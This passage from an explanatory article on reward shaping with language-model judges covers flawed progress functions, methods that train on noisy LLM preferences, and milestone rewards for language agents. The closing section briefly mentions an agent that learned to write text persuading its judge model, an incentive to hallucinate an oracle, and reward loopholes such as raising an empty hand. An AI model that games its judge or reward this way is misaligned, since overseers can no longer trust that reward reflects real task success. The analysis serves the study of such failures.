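One of those functions, which the paper includes as an example, has two faults that show how this can happen. One is that during "grasp object" it measures progress by the height of the robot's hand, whether or not the hand is holding anything. Raising an empty hand by 20 centimetres adds 0.4 to the progress score. Under a plain bonus, the robot would get that 0.4 again at every step it kept its hand in the air. Under shaping, it gets the 0.4 once and loses it when the hand comes down, so the fault can delay learning but can't produce unlimited reward.

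The other fault is at the end of the task. Progress rises towards 3 as the object approaches the goal, but the function returns 1 when the object arrives. A plain bonus would therefore give the robot almost three times as much per step for holding the object just short of the goal as for delivering it.

Shaping handles this fault only if progress at the end of an episode counts as zero. Otherwise, an episode that ends just short of the goal earns almost 3 in shaping rewards and one that ends with a delivery earns 1, so delivering gives the higher total only if the success bonus exceeds about 2. Zhang and colleagues don't mention this condition when they state the theorem.

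### Turning inconsistent answers into small rewards

A language model that compares situations often changes its answer when asked again, whereas a program like GPT-4o's makes the same mistake every time it runs. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) used this inconsistency in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*. They had a language model compare pairs of consecutive states and trained a small scoring model on the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent's reward was the change in score from one state to the next.

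Suppose that the language model compares states A and B many times and prefers A in a share c of its answers. Considering this pair alone, the training penalty is lowest when

score of A − score of B = log(c / (1 − c))

The difference in score is 2.2 if the model prefers A 90% of the time, 0.85 at 70% and zero at 50%. When the model chooses at random, the two states get the same score, so moving between them earns nothing. If the score itself were the reward and both states scored 3, the agent would earn 3 for every step it spent in either.

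The formula doesn't help with consistent mistakes. If the language model prefers the worse of two states 90% of the time, the agent loses 2.2 in reward for moving to the better one, no matter how often the researchers repeat the question.

#### Accuracy and results

Lin and colleagues tested this on three small grid worlds in which the agent has to reach a target. In two of them it must first unlock one or two doors. The table shows the share of 1,000 sampled pairs that each language model ranked correctly, followed by the accuracy of the scoring model trained on its answers.

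| Language model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69%, then 77% | 54%, then 55% | 58%, then 66% |
| Mixtral | 76%, then 89% | 65%, then 74% | 60%, then 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93%, then 98% | 89%, then 97% | 90%, then 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100%, then 100% | 98%, then 98% | 99%, then 99% |

The scoring model was usually more accurate than the answers it learned from, because it combined many answers about similar states. With one answer per pair from GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B, agents rewarded for changes in score did at least as well as agents trained on the task's own reward. With Mixtral or Llama 3 8B, they failed on both tasks with locked doors, and so did agents that received the score itself as the reward.

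To find out how many answers per pair would make up for such errors, the researchers took correct rankings for the task with two locked doors and reversed some at random. At 60% accuracy, agents earned almost nothing with one answer per pair, but their average reward was nearly the maximum with ten.

If each pair of states gets ten answers, each independently right 60% of the time, the answers favour the correct state in about 63% of pairs, tie in 20% and favour the wrong state in 17%. The wrong preferences also tend to be weak, so they produce small rewards. But the simulation made the errors independent, whereas a real language model that misunderstands the task may give the same wrong answer ten times.

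Mixtral's real errors were at least partly random. In tests with five training runs each, using five answers per pair instead of one led to faster learning and higher rewards on all four tasks. The improvement was largest on the task with one locked door. The researchers did not test this on the task with two locked doors.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) extended the method to teams, with the language model judging each agent's contribution separately. In one task, two agents have to press two switches to open a door. At 80% simulated accuracy, training on four answers per pair raised the team's reward to the best possible level. At 70%, agents trained on one answer per pair failed, while training on four produced some useful policies. These results come from three training runs per setting.

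Repetition can't fix the problem that arose in a robot task called Hopper. A one-legged robot had to learn to move forward without falling, so the prompt asked which of two consecutive states had the higher speed. The rewards from Mixtral and Llama 3 8B ended up encouraging the robot to go faster, not simply to move forward. In this task, rewarding the score directly worked better than rewarding its change. Lin and colleagues suspect that the prompt suited only the stronger models.

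#### No success signal in the sum

Whereas PRM4RL added the change in score to a success signal, Lin and colleagues used it as nearly the whole reward, adding only a penalty for each step or, in one task, for the force used. The agents needed some such penalty because the changes in score cancel out when an agent wanders off and comes back, so without a penalty it has no reason to avoid detours or finish quickly.

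The cancellation still stops agents from earning rewards by going back and forth. But without a success signal, the agent aims for whichever state has the highest score, so an error in that score changes what it learns to do. Müller and Kudenko raise this objection, noting that the method can lead to suboptimal policies.

VLM-PBRS keeps the success signal, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images from the agent's experience, and a second network learns a potential from these comparisons. The system caps the potential at 0.9 and sets it to zero at the end of an episode, so the last step to the goal always earns at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Each time the potential changes, the system recalculates the rewards of the agent's stored experience.

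Müller and Kudenko argue that wrong labels in such a system reduce the time saved but don't harm the final policy, and that a cheap model is therefore good enough. In simulated robot tasks, their agents learned from less experience with the model's help than without it, and the saving depended on how accurate the labels were.

### Progress rewards for language agents

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, used the same idea to train agents that are themselves language models. The agents worked on household tasks in ALFWorld and science tasks in ScienceWorld, where the only reward came at the end. For each task, the researchers prepared an ordered list of milestones from one successful demonstration and gave each milestone a value from 0 to 1. A language model then judged which milestone the agent had reached, and the agent received the change in value as a reward,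 on top of the reward for success.

Seven pretrained models, with no extra training for judging these tasks, correctly identified which of two situations was further along 92.5% of the time on average. They were less accurate at placing a situation at the right milestone, averaging 74.7%, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing. Agents with the progress reward succeeded more often than agents trained on the final outcome alone in every configuration that Zhao and colleagues tested.

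However, their method doesn't fully keep the guarantee. In calculating the value of a step, it multiplies each later reward by an extra factor ρ for each step of delay, so that nearby progress counts for more. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and there is no other discounting. If an agent moves from progress 0 to 0.5 and back, the first move counts for 0.5 and the return for −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so the round trip is valued at 0.25 from the start instead of 0. The terms cancel completely only when ρ is 1, because the theorem requires the shaping formula and the agent's total reward to use the same discount. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a smaller ρ, and the evidence for the method in that case is that the agents succeeded more often.

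### Where shaping offers no protection

Shaping preserves whatever the success signal rewards, including its mistakes. It would not have removed the incentive to hallucinate the oracle, because the game's own check counted that as success. The same problem arises when a vision-language model provides the success signal for a robot. If the model gives full reward for opening a drawer that stayed shut, shaping does not correct the error.

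The guarantee also means that the model's score can't add preferences that the success signal leaves out. Suppose a robot earns its success reward for pouring nuts onto a plate, whether or not it spills some. A language model might give careful pouring a higher progress score, but under shaping this can't make a careful policy better than a careless one that succeeds equally often. A designer who wants the robot to pour carefully has to include care in the success signal or use a bonus from the model that can change the best policy. With such a bonus, errors in the model's judgement can also change the best policy.

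Many of the tasks where people most want a language model's judgement have no success signal to keep. No program can check whether a negotiator was considerate or a letter was well written. A designer could still use shaping to spread a judge model's final verdict over the earlier steps, but that verdict would still determine which policy was best. An agent like Liu's, which learned to write text that persuaded its judge, would get just as much reward as it did without shaping.
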